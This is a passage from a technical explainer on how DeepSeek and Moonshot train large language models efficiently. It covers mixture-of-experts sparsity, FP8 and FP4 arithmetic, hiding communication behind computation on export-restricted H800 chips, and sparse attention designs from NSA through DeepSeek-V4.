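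A fairer comparison is with a dense model that performs as well as V3. Nobody has measured how large that model would need to be, but DeepSeek's earlier experiments allow a rough guess. The 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model roughly equalled a dense model with 6.9 billion parameters, and the 145-billion-parameter one equalled a dense model with 67 billion. Both dense sizes are fairly close to the square root of the product of total and active parameters, which comes to 6.8 and 57 billion. The same formula gives 158 billion for V3. If it holds, the mixture-of-experts design cut V3's training arithmetic by a factor of about four rather than 18. This estimate extrapolates from only two models, both of which use a much larger fraction of their parameters than V3 does.

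### More experts for the same arithmetic

A lab can keep adding inactive parameters if they require no arithmetic. Before training Kimi K2, Moonshot studied how far this helps. It defined sparsity as the total number of experts divided by the number each token uses, so V3's sparsity is 256/8 = 32. It then trained small models that used eight routed experts per token but varied in their total number of experts. To reach the same prediction error, models with a sparsity of 48 needed 1.69 times less compute than those with a sparsity of 8, 1.39 times less than those at 16 and 1.15 times less than those at 32, according to *Kimi K2* (2025).

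By these figures, each doubling of the number of experts cuts the required compute by a factor of about 1.2 but nearly doubles the parameters the lab has to store. Moonshot also tested a sparsity of 64 but chose 48 to limit infrastructure complexity. The choice relied on extrapolating from experiments that used around 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP each to K2's final run, which used about 3 × 10²⁴.

The table applies the six-operations rule to K2, V3 and the two versions of DeepSeek-V4.

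| Model | Total parameters (billion) | Active parameters (billion) | Routed experts used | Sparsity | Pre-training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 8 of 256 | 32 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 1,040 | 32.6 | 8 of 384 | 48 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | 6 of 256 | 43 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 6 of 384 | 64 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that before post-training, V4-Flash beat V3.2, a later version of V3, on most of DeepSeek's tests. V4-Flash has about a third as many active parameters as V3.2, though it was also trained on more than twice as much text as V3 and uses a new form of attention.

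DeepSeek's 16-billion-parameter model had no experts in its first layer, because that layer's load was especially slow to even out, and V3 had none in its first three. V4 has experts in every layer, but its first three use hash routing, in which a fixed formula assigns experts by the token's identity. The same token therefore always goes to the same experts, and the router doesn't have to learn the assignments. In DeepSeek's early 2-billion-parameter tests, a model that used hash routing throughout did worse than Switch Transformer, with an error of 1.932 against 1.881.

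Training V4 was also less smooth than training V3. The prediction error repeatedly spiked, and DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers. Routing seemed to make these values worse. Restarting from an earlier point helped only temporarily. Capping the extreme values worked, as did choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the model's parameters. Using the older copy slows training by about 20%, so the software does this only after a spike. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why either measure works.

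Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026 according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Each token uses 16 of 896 routed experts and two shared ones. To make so many experts practical, K3 first compresses the token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, which halves the size of each expert. *Multi-View Latent MoE* (2026) describes a small model with the same kind of compression. Moonshot says K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 overall, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, but this figure includes the effect of new forms of attention as well as the experts.

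Labs outside China use similar designs. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) shows that the South Korean model A.X K2, part of a government programme, has the same arrangement of experts as V3. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B sends each token to 4 of 128 experts.

Sparsity is useful only up to a point. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that mixtures of experts overfit more than dense models when training repeats the same text, which matters to labs that are running out of new text. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that using fewer FLOPs no longer saves time once each expert receives too few tokens.

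An H800 needs to perform about 300 operations per byte fetched to run at full speed, so an expert with 16-bit parameters has to process about 300 tokens at a time. If tokens are spread evenly across the experts, V3 therefore needs about 9,500 tokens at once, K2 about 14,000 and V4-Pro about 19,000. Pre-training batches easily meet this requirement because they contain millions of tokens, but in text generation only a service with thousands of simultaneous users can. Such a service also has to store all the parameters, including the inactive ones.

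## FP8 arithmetic and hidden communication on restricted chips

A mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic in a training run, but training time also depends on how fast the chips do it. For V3, DeepSeek raised this speed by doing most of the multiplications in FP8, an 8-bit format that the H800 can process twice as fast as BF16. It also scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while computing and rarely had to wait.

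### What goes wrong in 8 bits

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a mantissa that holds its digits. BF16 has 8 bits for the exponent and 7 for the mantissa, while E4M3, the version of FP8 DeepSeek chose, has only 4 and 3. Between 1 and 2, E4M3 has just eight values (1, 1.125, 1.25 and so on), so 1.05 rounds to 1. Its largest value is 448, and anything much bigger overflows. Anything smaller than about 0.001 underflows, meaning it becomes zero.

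Training programs therefore rescale numbers before converting them. The usual method multiplies a whole matrix by the factor that turns its largest value into 448, then reverses the scaling after the calculation. This works badly when a matrix contains outliers, a few values far larger than the rest. If the largest value is 100, the factor is 4.48, so a value of 0.0002 becomes 0.0009, which FP8 rounds to zero.

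DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own factor. In the vectors that pass between layers, a group is a tile of 128 consecutive numbers from one token's vector. In the parameters, it is a 128-by-128 block. If the largest value in the tile containing 0.0002 is 0.001, the factor is 448,000 and 0.0002 becomes 89.6. FP8 rounds this to 88, which converts back to 0.000196, an error of less than 2%. An outlier now affects only the other 127 numbers in its tile.

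Small groups also let DeepSeek use E4M3 throughout. Earlier schemes switched for backpropagation to E5M2, which has a wider range but coarser steps. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), a study of how low precision affects training, reports no known work before V3 that used groups as small as 128 numbers or E4M3 in backpropagation.

Backpropagation needs some of the tiles to cover one number from each of 128 tokens instead of 128 numbers from one token, so the program has to convert them again. Square blocks would avoid this step. But when DeepSeek used them for the gradients (the error signals that pass back through the layers), a 16-billion-parameter model diverged in a run of about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek suspects that gradients vary too much between tokens for several tokens to share a scaling factor.

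### Adding up the products

Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products. The H800's tensor cores, which do the multiplication, keep only about 14 bits of the running total when the inputs are in FP8. At that precision, a total of 8,192 can only change in steps of 1, so adding 0.9 leaves it at 8,192 no matter how many times the chip repeats the addition. *Training Deep Neural Networks with 8-bit Floating Point Numbers* (2018) calls this effect swamping. When DeepSeek multiplied random matrices with sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2%.

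The 2018 paper proposed adding up short runs of products separately, then combining the subtotals. DeepSeek does this after every 128 products. The chip's general-purpose units take the subtotal from the tensor cores, apply the scaling factors and add it to a 32-bit total. The tensor cores can work on other products in the meantime, so the step adds little time, although Zhao and colleagues say the extra data movement reduces efficiency.

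Export controls did not cause this weakness. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) describes the same 14-bit limit across Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) found a similar limit in the related Ada generation. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can apply separate scaling factors to small groups of values in hardware.

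DeepSeek kept the most sensitive parts of the model in BF16 or 32-bit numbers, including attention, the routers, the initial conversion of tokens into vectors, and the final calculation of probabilities. It also kept a 32-bit master copy of the parameters, because many of the adjustments after a batch are too small to register in 8 bits.

### How close FP8 comes to BF16

To validate the method, DeepSeek trained one model with about 16 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and another with about 230 billion on 0.9 trillion, each in both FP8 and BF16. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the prediction error with FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the error with BF16, which DeepSeek considers normal random variation between runs. If the prediction error is about 2, 0.25% of it is 0.005. DeepSeek's load-balancing method reduced the error in small models by the same amount, so an increase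 close to 0.25% would matter.

Other developers have found similar differences. Ant Group used the same tiles and blocks for Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that over 900 billion tokens, the model's prediction error differed from a BF16 run's by about 0.1% on average and at most 0.25%. *Puro-2B* (2026) reports that a similar scheme raised the prediction error of five small models by 0.0031 to 0.0039.

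A different FP8 scheme failed in the training of Apertus, an open Swiss model. Its developers switched to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens, using a standard method called current scaling. The prediction error rose by only about 0.01 at first, but it rose further after another 300 billion tokens, and they went back to BF16 (*Apertus*, 2025, appendix). They later trained stably in FP8 by changing where the model normalises its vectors, so the scaling method may not have been the only cause of the failure. *To FP8 and Back Again* argues that new schemes need rigorous checks because they may match BF16 only on the architectures and settings their developers tuned them for.

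### How much time FP8 saves

FP8 doubles the H800's peak speed, but training speeds up by much less. Ling-1T gained about 15% in utilisation and Apertus 26% in throughput. The South Korean model A.X K1 gained about 10%, according to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). Larger gains are possible in dense models. *FP8-LM* (2023) measured a 75% speed-up on a 175-billion-parameter model.

Mixture-of-experts models gain less from FP8 than dense models because they spend less of their training time on matrix multiplication. Nvidia found in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) that matrix multiplication takes about 70% of training time for the dense LLaMA-3.1 405B but less than half for V3. If a run spends half its time on BF16 multiplications, doubling their speed cuts the total time by a quarter, making the run 1.33 times as fast.

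The multiplications also don't reach twice the speed in practice. In tests on an H100, *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO* measured 59% of peak FP8 speed for square matrices with 4,096 rows, 44% for 2,048 and only 11% for 1,024. The matrices in V3's experts are 7,168 by 2,048. DeepSeek gives the theoretical doubling in speed for V3 but no measured gain.

### Sending tokens between servers

DeepSeek divided V3's layers into 16 stages on different chips and spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. In every expert layer, the chips send each token's vector to the eight routed experts it uses (dispatch) and then return the results (combine).

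H800s in the same server exchange data over NVLink, the link that Nvidia slowed for the Chinese market. Its official speed is 400 gigabytes a second counting both directions, or 200 in each direction, of which about 160 is achievable. Data travels between servers over InfiniBand, a network for computing clusters, at 50 gigabytes a second per chip.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated how long dispatch would take if all of it went over InfiniBand in 16-bit numbers:

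2 bytes × 8 experts × 7,168 numbers × 58 layers × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 10²⁰ bytes

With 2,048 chips at 50 gigabytes a second each, that transfer takes a little over 11 days. Returning the results takes at least as long, and backpropagation repeats both transfers, bringing the total to about 45 days. The pre-training run lasted 54 days, and Epoch thinks the full communication time could easily have exceeded that. Nvidia also found that unoptimised transfers can take up to 60% of the training time for a model like V3.

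DeepSeek first reduced the amount of data it sent by dispatching tokens in FP8, which halved their size. It returned the results in BF16 because they need more precision. Zhao and colleagues also tried an 8-bit format with logarithmically spaced values, which was more accurate than FP8, but they did not use it because converting to it and back could add 50% to 100% overhead to the transfer.

DeepSeek also sent each token to a server only once, even if several of the token's experts were there. NVLink then passed the token to the chips that held those experts. Eight experts chosen at random would be on 5.3 of the eight servers on average, so this alone reduces the number of copies from 8 to 5.3. Node-limited routing reduces it to at most 4. For every token, the router adds up each server's two highest affinity scores, picks the four servers with the highest sums and then chooses the eight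 experts from those servers. As a result, a token sometimes cannot use one of its best experts.

### Hiding the transfers behind computation

Even with these savings, communication took about as long as computation. DeepSeek therefore wrote DualPipe, a schedule that runs the two at the same time.

The 16 stages work like an assembly line. The program divides each batch into small parts, and while the second stage processes the first part, the first stage starts on the next one. Each part later returns through the stages in reverse order for backpropagation. DualPipe pairs a part moving forward with another moving back. While the chip computes attention for one part, it exchanges the other's tokens with other chips, and then the two parts swap roles.

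The schedule also shortens the time that stages sit idle at the start and end of each batch. Suppose that part of a batch takes one second to pass forward through a stage and two seconds to pass back, with one of those two seconds spent calculating the changes to the parameters. Leaving communication aside, DeepSeek's formulas give 45 seconds of idle time per batch for the standard schedule, 15 for an earlier improvement called ZB1P and 14 for DualPipe. DualPipe's main advantage over ZB1P is therefore the hidden communication. In V3's actual training, each batch took about 20 seconds, of which 2 were idle.

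DualPipe feeds data into the pipeline from both ends, so it needs two copies of the parameters. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), later work showed that this part of the design is unnecessary.

Communication still takes up some of the chip's computing capacity. An H800 has 132 processor units, and DeepSeek reserved 20 of them, or 15%, for sending, forwarding and receiving data. The tensor cores in these units sit idle. DeepSeek programmed the transfers partly in PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language, to keep them from interfering with the other units. It has asked chip makers to move this work to separate hardware.

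### Which methods depend on the restricted links

Most of these methods would also help on an unrestricted H100. FP8 works the same way on the H100 and the H800. Node-limited routing and DualPipe mainly address slow InfiniBand connections, whose speed the export controls did not change. Sending one copy of the data to each server and forwarding it over NVLink makes even more sense on the H100, because its NVLink is nine times as fast as InfiniBand, compared with four times for the H800.

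DeepSeek's clearest response to the slower NVLink was to avoid tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrices across the chips in a server. The chips must then exchange results within every layer, which Zhao and colleagues considered inefficient at the H800's link speed. Splitting the matrices would have saved memory, but DeepSeek saved it in other ways, such as recomputing some intermediate results during backpropagation instead of storing them. DeepSeek might have avoided tensor parallelism even with H100s. Nvidia advises against splitting small experts, because the pieces are too small to use a chip efficiently.

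### How well V3 used its chips

Dividing the FLOP of V3's pre-training by its chip-hours, converted to seconds, gives the average speed of each chip:

3.3 × 10²⁴ / (2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

This speed is about 35% of the H800's peak in BF16 and 17% of its peak in FP8. Zhao and colleagues report a higher speed because they also count the comparison of queries with keys, which the six-operations rule leaves out. Including it raises the arithmetic from 222 to 250 billion FLOP per token.

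| What the figure counts | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six operations per active parameter | 343 | 35% | 17% |
| Also comparisons with earlier tokens | 385 | 39% | 19% |
| Also comparisons with later tokens, which the model ignores | 432 | 44% | 22% |

The measured speed matches the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported. Zhao and colleagues give a rate of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days.

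V3 mixed the two formats, so neither peak is an exact basis for comparison, but the figures are ordinary by either one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends aiming for utilisation above 40%. Epoch AI estimated V3's utilisation at 23% of the FP8 peak, assuming that DeepSeek had a slower version of the H800 than the one Zhao and colleagues describe. It called this "unspectacular" and thought the puzzle was why the run had cost so much, rather than so little. It explained that mixture-of-experts models are hard to train efficiently because of the communication between experts. By this account, the run was cheap because V3 needed little arithmetic, which its chips performed at a normal speed.

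Nvidia's tests support this explanation. Its engineers trained the same model on 1,024 H100s, which have full-speed links, using similar FP8 scaling, and reached 368 trillion FLOP/s per chip. DeepSeek had reached about the same speed on H800s, so its engineering seems to have made up for most of the effect of their slower links. Nvidia's newer GB200 system reached 1,048 trillion FLOP/s per chip on this model, far more than better scheduling could get out of an H800.

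### Waves of experts in V4

DeepSeek kept DualPipe for V4, with some changes, but removed the limit on how many servers each token can be sent to. It redesigned how it distributes the model across chips to keep training efficient without that limit.

V4 also overlaps communication and computation within a single expert layer. Ordinarily, the chips send out all the tokens, run the experts and then return all the results. V4's software instead divides the experts into small groups, called waves, and each wave starts computing as soon as its tokens arrive. While one wave computes, the chips send the tokens for the next wave and return the results of finished ones. A single program, or kernel, handles all these steps, and DeepSeek has published the version for Nvidia chips as MegaMoE.

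*DeepSeek-V4* reports that this made general inference workloads, which run a finished model, 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast in tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips. The baseline was well-optimised software that runs the steps separately. The speed-up reached 1.96 times where delays matter most, such as when generating answers for reinforcement learning. These gains do not apply to pre-training, where DualPipe already hid most of the communication.

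From this work DeepSeek derived a rule for how fast a chip's links need to be. An expert contains three matrices, each with h × d numbers, where h is the length of the token's vector and d is the width of the expert. At two operations per number, processing one token takes 6hd FLOP. The transfers move h bytes on the way there in FP8 and 2h bytes on the way back in BF16. The ratio is

6hd FLOP / 3h bytes = 2d FLOP per byte

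V4-Pro's experts have a width of 3,072, so the chip does 6,144 operations for every byte it transfers. A link speed of 1 gigabyte a second is therefore enough for about 6.1 trillion FLOP/s. V3's experts have a width of 2,048, so the same link speed is enough for a third less compute. The next table applies this rule to each link's speed in one direction.

| Link | Speed (GB/s) | Covers with V4-Pro's experts (trillion FLOP/s) | Covers with V3's experts (trillion FLOP/s) |
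|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand, both chips | 50 | 307 | 205 |
| NVLink, H800 | 200 | 1,229 | 819 |
| NVLink, H100 | 450 | 2,765 | 1,843 |

At its FP8 peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, an H800 would finish computing before its NVLink finished transferring data with either model. But the H100, which has the same arithmetic speed, reached at most 1,168 trillion in the tests of FP8 multiplication. At that speed, the H800's slower NVLink is fast enough for V4-Pro. InfiniBand can support only about a quarter of that speed, so it is the bottleneck for both restricted and unrestricted chips. This is why it helps to send only one copy to each server and to overlap transfers with attention as well as with the experts.

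The rule also means that faster links bring little benefit once they are fast enough to hide the transfers. DeepSeek suggests that chip designers aim for that point instead of adding as much bandwidth as they can. Its fused kernel has also run into a power limit, because a chip that computes, reads memory and communicates at once can exceed its power budget and slow down.

### Four-bit experts

DeepSeek used fewer than 8 bits for some of the numbers in V4. In post-training, it converted the routed experts' parameters to FP4, a 4-bit format with one scaling factor for every 32 numbers. These experts hold about 1.55 trillion of V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters. Storing them in FP4 instead of FP8 saves more than 700 gigabytes, roughly the memory of nine H800s.

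During this stage, the program rounds the 32-bit master copy of each parameter to FP4 and then converts it to FP8 for the calculation, so the model can adapt to the rounding before release. The conversion from FP4 to FP8 loses no information, because FP8's wider range can absorb the separate scaling factors as long as they do not differ too much within a block. DeepSeek checked that V4's parameters meet this condition, so it could reuse its FP8 training software unchanged.

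Four-bit storage reduces how much the chip has to read from memory when it generates text, both for users and during reinforcement learning. Current chips multiply FP4 by FP8 no faster than they multiply two FP8 numbers, though DeepSeek expects that future hardware could do the mixed multiplication a third more efficiently.

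## Sparse attention learned in training, from NSA to DeepSeek-V4

MLA shrinks what a model stores for each token, but every new token still attends to all the earlier ones. With sparse attention, it attends to only some of them. OpenAI published sparse transformers in 2019 and used the technique in GPT-3, according to *DeepSeek tests “sparse attention” to slash AI processing costs*, though how much Western labs use it today is not public. DeepSeek focused on training the model to choose which tokens to attend to. It published three designs: Native Sparse Attention (NSA) in February 2025, DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) in September 2025 and the compressed attention of V4 in April 2026.

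### Why long texts are expensive

Full attention compares each token in a text with itself and every earlier token. A text of L tokens therefore requires about L²/2 comparisons, and a text twice as long requires about four times as many.

In V3, the compute for attention grows with the length of the text and eventually exceeds the compute for the active parameters. For each earlier token, a head compares a query with a key of 192 numbers and adds a weighted value of 128 numbers, which takes 2 × (192 + 128) = 640 operations. Over 128 heads and 61 layers, that comes to about 5 million FLOP. The active parameters take 2 × 37 = 74 billion FLOP per token, however long the text is. Attention adds 20 billion FLOP at position 4,000 and 640 billion at position 128,000, almost nine times as much as the parameters.

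DeepSeek did most of V3's pre-training on short texts, so attention added little to the compute required. Attention takes more compute when a lab trains on long documents, has a model write long chains of reasoning in reinforcement learning, or serves programs that read whole code repositories. To generate text, the model must also read its cache of earlier tokens' keys and values. *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that attention takes up 70% to 80% of the time needed to generate a token in a text of 64,000 tokens.

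### Selecting tokens after training

Most attention weights are close to zero, so a model should be able to skip most tokens without much loss. Before NSA, most methods tried this on models already trained with full attention.

Yuan and colleagues tested several of these methods on LongBench, a set of tasks with long texts, and let each query use 2,560 tokens. Full attention scored 43.7 on average, compared with 30.3 for H2O, 38.3 for InfLLM and 39.2 for Quest. A fourth method, which computed full attention first and then kept only the tokens with the highest scores, scored 42.3. It saves no time, but it shows how well a perfect choice of tokens would do. Most of the other three methods' loss therefore came from choosing the wrong tokens. The rest came from the model itself, which had learned to spread its attention widely. They cite a finding that the top 20% of tokens receive only about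 70% of the total attention weight.

These methods also reduce running time by less than they reduce computation. H2O speeds up generation but needs computationally heavy preparation while the model processes the prompt, and MInference speeds up only prompt processing. Quest has each head select its own tokens, which works badly when heads share keys and values, as in GQA. If 16 heads share a cache and each selects 1,000 tokens, the chip has to fetch every token that any of them selected, up to 16,000. Scattered tokens are also slow to fetch, because chips read long continuous stretches of memory much faster than single entries.

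None of this reduces the compute needed for training, because the model has already been trained with full attention. Some selection methods could not be used in training at all, because they group tokens by clustering or hashing, and backpropagation cannot compute gradients through those steps.

### Native Sparse Attention

NSA trains the model with sparse attention from the start. Each query looks at the earlier text in three ways, or branches, and the layer adds up the results:

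output(t) = g₁ · A(compressed) + g₂ · A(selected) + g₃ · A(window)

Each A is ordinary attention over a shortened list of keys and values. The gates g₁, g₂ and g₃ are numbers between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from the token's vector.

The compressed branch gives a coarse view of the whole text. A small network turns the keys of each block of 32 consecutive tokens into one key, and does the same with their values. A new block starts every 16 tokens, so the blocks overlap.

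The selected branch divides the text into blocks of 64 tokens and restores detail by reading 16 of them in full: the first block, the two most recent ones and the 13 ranked most relevant. The ranking uses attention weights that the compressed branch has already computed, so it takes almost no extra compute. Those weights also affect the model's output, so ordinary training improves them.

The window branch covers the last 512 tokens. Nearby tokens are so useful for predicting the next one that a model can rely on them and never learn to use the other two branches. NSA therefore gives each branch its own keys and values.

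Selecting whole blocks is efficient because the chip can read each one in a single continuous pass. All the attention heads that share keys and values use the same blocks, so the chip fetches each block only once per group.

In a text of 65,536 tokens, a query attends to 4,096 compressed entries, 16 × 64 = 1,024 selected tokens and 512 recent ones. The total is 5,632 entries, 11.6 times fewer than with full attention. In a text of 8,192 tokens, the total is 2,048, or four times fewer. The number of compressed entries still grows with the length of the text, so NSA's total computation is still quadratic, but for very long texts it approaches a sixteenth of the computation of full attention.

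To test the design, Yuan and colleagues trained two mixture-of-experts models, each with 27 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. One used NSA and the other used full attention with GQA. They trained each model on 270 billion tokens in texts of 8,000 tokens, which took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and then trained it further on texts of 32,000 tokens. To prepare both models for AIME, a mathematics competition, they also trained them on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

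| Test | Full attention | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine general tests | 44.3 | 45.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 56.7 | 56.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 48.6 | 52.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 48.2 | 46.6 |
| LongBench (long texts) | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| AIME 2024, answers of up to 16,000 tokens | 9.2 | 14.6 |

The sparse model did slightly better overall. Yuan and colleagues suggest that sparsity forces the model to focus on the most important information and filters out noise. But the general tests mostly use short texts, in which NSA skips little. NSA also has more attention parameters because it uses separate keys and values, which may explain part of its lead. The AIME gap is fewer than two of the competition's 30 problems. The results support the narrower claim that training a model of this size with sparse attention causes no measurable loss in performance.

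On A100 chips, NSA computed attention over 64,000 tokens 9.0 times as fast as an efficient implementation of full attention, and the corresponding part of backpropagation 6.0 times as fast. These figures are for attention alone, so a whole training run would speed up by less. For generation, Yuan and colleagues give a speed-up of 11.6 times, which is the ratio of memory reads calculated above, not a measured time.

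DeepSeek also tried training a separate component to predict which blocks matter, with an extra loss to make it match the real attention weights. In a 3-billion-parameter model, this gave a higher prediction error than NSA. Seven months later, DeepSeek used a similar component in DSA.

### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, an experimental model with DSA, in September 2025 and the final V3.2 in December. It built both from V3.1-Terminus, the last version of V3.1, which it had trained with full attention.

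DSA adds a small component to each layer, the lightning indexer, which scores every earlier token before the main attention runs. The indexer has its own heads, each with a query q_j(t) and a weight w_j(t), and a single key k(s) for each earlier token. The score of token s for token t is

I(t,s) = Σ w_j(t) · ReLU(q_j(t) · k(s)), summed over the indexer's heads

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose there are two heads, with weights 1 and 0.5. A token whose dot products are 4 and −2 scores 1 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 4. A token whose dot products are 3 and 3 scores 1 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5, so it ranks higher. The layer picks the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and applies MLA only to their latent vectors. In a text of 128,000 tokens, it picks 1.6% of the tokens.

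DSA selects single tokens, while NSA selects blocks. This is practical partly because all 128 heads of an MLA layer use the same latent vector for each token, so each vector the chip fetches serves every head.

The indexer still scores every earlier token, so its work grows with the square of the text length, but each score takes little compute. If V3.2's indexer is the same size as V4's (64 heads with 128 numbers each), scoring one token takes 16,384 operations per layer. MLA takes 278,528 operations per token in each layer during generation, 17 times as many. The indexer can also run in FP8.

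*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes how DeepSeek trained the indexer in two stages. In the first, DeepSeek kept full attention and froze the rest of the model. For each token, it summed the attention weights across all heads and trained the indexer to reproduce the resulting distribution. This stage lasted 1,000 steps and used 2.1 billion tokens. In the second stage, DeepSeek switched on the selection and trained the whole model on 943.7 billion tokens to adapt it to attending to only 2,048 tokens at a time. The indexer continued to learn from the attention weights, but only those of the selected tokens, while the rest of the model learned from its prediction error.

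The two stages together used about 6% as many tokens as V3's pre-training. Adding DSA to an existing model takes much less training because the model already has its knowledge and attention patterns. Its full attention gives the indexer a target to copy at every position. In a new model, the attention weights mean little at first, so an indexer that copied them would learn to select the wrong tokens. This may be why DeepSeek's earlier experiment, which trained the selector along with a new model, did worse. Zhipu also added DSA to GLM-5 late in training.

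DeepSeek gave V3.2-Exp the same post-training as V3.1-Terminus, so comparing the two models is also a fairly clean test of how the retrofit affects quality. The Decoder's *Deepseek slashes API prices by up to 75 percent* lists the results.

| Test | V3.1-Terminus | V3.2-Exp |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 80.7 | 79.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21.7 | 19.8 |
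| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 86.1 | 83.6 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 2,046 | 2,121 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 38.5 | 40.1 |

DeepSeek attributes the losses to shorter answers in reasoning tests and reports that the losses disappear when both models write about the same number of tokens. Few of these tests involve very long texts, where sparse attention is most likely to hurt performance. But on AA-LCR, an independent test with long documents, V3.2-Exp scored four points higher than its predecessor. V3.2-Exp had also trained on nearly a trillion more tokens, which could have made up for a small loss from sparsity.

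The Decoder, citing DeepSeek's figures, reports that at a context length of 128,000 tokens, DSA cut the cost of processing a prompt token by a factor of about 3.5 and the cost of generating a token by a factor of 6 to 7. DeepSeek lowered its prices on the same day, from $0.56 to $0.28 per million input tokens and from $1.68 to $0.42 per million output tokens. These price cuts do not directly measure the savings from DSA, because DeepSeek charges the same price per token for short texts, where DSA saves little.

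### Two kinds of compression in V4

DSA leaves two problems for texts of a million tokens. It saves no memory, because the model must keep every token in case the indexer selects it. At that length, the indexer also becomes the main use of compute. *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (Fu, Wang and Li, 2026) makes the same point about any indexer that scans the whole text.

V4 deals with both problems by merging tokens before it selects them. It uses two kinds of layer, which alternate.

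The first, Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA), turns every four tokens into one entry of 512 numbers, which serves as both key and value. The entry is a weighted average, and the layer learns how much weight to give each token for each of the 512 numbers. Each entry also draws on the four tokens before its own, to avoid hard boundaries between groups. The indexer then scores the compressed entries, as in DSA, and selects 1,024 in V4-Pro or 512 in V4-Flash.

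Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) merges every 128 tokens into one entry. A million tokens become 7,812 entries, few enough for the layer to attend to all of them without an indexer.

A query can use a compressed entry only once the block is complete, because an unfinished block would include tokens the model has not yet predicted. Both kinds of layer therefore also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed.

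V4-Pro has 61 layers. The first two use HCA, and the other 59 alternate, starting with CSA, which makes 30 CSA layers and 31 HCA layers. At a million tokens, a query reads

- 1,024 + 128 = 1,152 entries in each CSA layer, after the indexer has scored 250,000
- 7,812 + 128 = 7,940 entries in each HCA layer

The next table adds these up over all layers and compares the totals with those for V3 and V3.2, as if those models could handle texts of that length.

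| Model | Entries the indexers score | Entries attention reads |
|---|---|---|
| V3 (full attention) | none | 61,000,000 |
| V3.2 (DSA) | 61,000,000 | 124,928 |
| V4-Pro (CSA and HCA) | 7,500,000 | 280,700 |

V4-Pro's attention reads more than twice as many entries as V3.2's. The saving comes from the indexers, which together score an eighth as much because half the layers have no indexer and the rest score compressed text.

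*DeepSeek-V4* reports that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as many FLOP as V3.2 to generate a token, measured in equivalent FP8 operations. The counts above reproduce this figure. The following table gives billions of FLOP per token, assuming that V3.2's indexer is as large as V4's. A 16-bit operation counts as two FP8 operations and a 4-bit operation as half of one.

| Part of the model | V3.2 | V4-Pro |
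|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 74 | 98 |
| Indexers | 1,000 | 61 |
| Attention | 70 | 147 |
| Total | 1,144 | 306 |

The indexers account for 87% of V3.2's total but only about 20% of V4-Pro's. Their compute falls by a factor of 16. Compression and the layers without an indexer together reduce it by a factor of 8, and 4-bit arithmetic halves the remainder.

V4-Pro's cache is 10% the size of V3.2's. V3.2 stores 61 entries per token, one for each layer. V4-Pro stores an average of 30/4 + 31/128 = 7.7 entries per token, and each is slightly smaller. V4-Flash, which has fewer layers and fewer active parameters, needs 10% of V3.2's FLOP and 7% of its cache.

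DeepSeek trained V4 from scratch, starting with dense attention. V4-Flash used dense attention for the first trillion of its 32 trillion tokens, and V4-Pro used it for longer. DeepSeek switched to sparse attention when it lengthened the training texts to 64,000 tokens, after a short warm-up of the indexer like the one for V3.2.

The model can process a million tokens with a reasonable amount of compute, but it does not use them all equally well. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a test that hides eight similar items in a long text and asks for a particular one. V4-Pro's accuracy stayed above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens but fell to 0.59 at a million. Models with full attention also get worse as texts get longer, so without a full-attention version of V4 for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the decline comes from compression.

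### Sharing between layers in V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash on 10 September. It has 552 billion parameters, not counting a separate lookup memory, and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. V4 shortened the cache by merging neighbouring tokens. V4.1-Flash also lets layers share cache entries, in a design called CSA2.

A CSA2 layer works in one of three modes. In Full mode, it computes its own compressed entries and runs the indexer. In Reindex mode, it uses the entries of an earlier layer but makes its own selection from them. In Reuse mode, it borrows both the entries and the selection. Every layer still has its own queries and window of 128 recent tokens.

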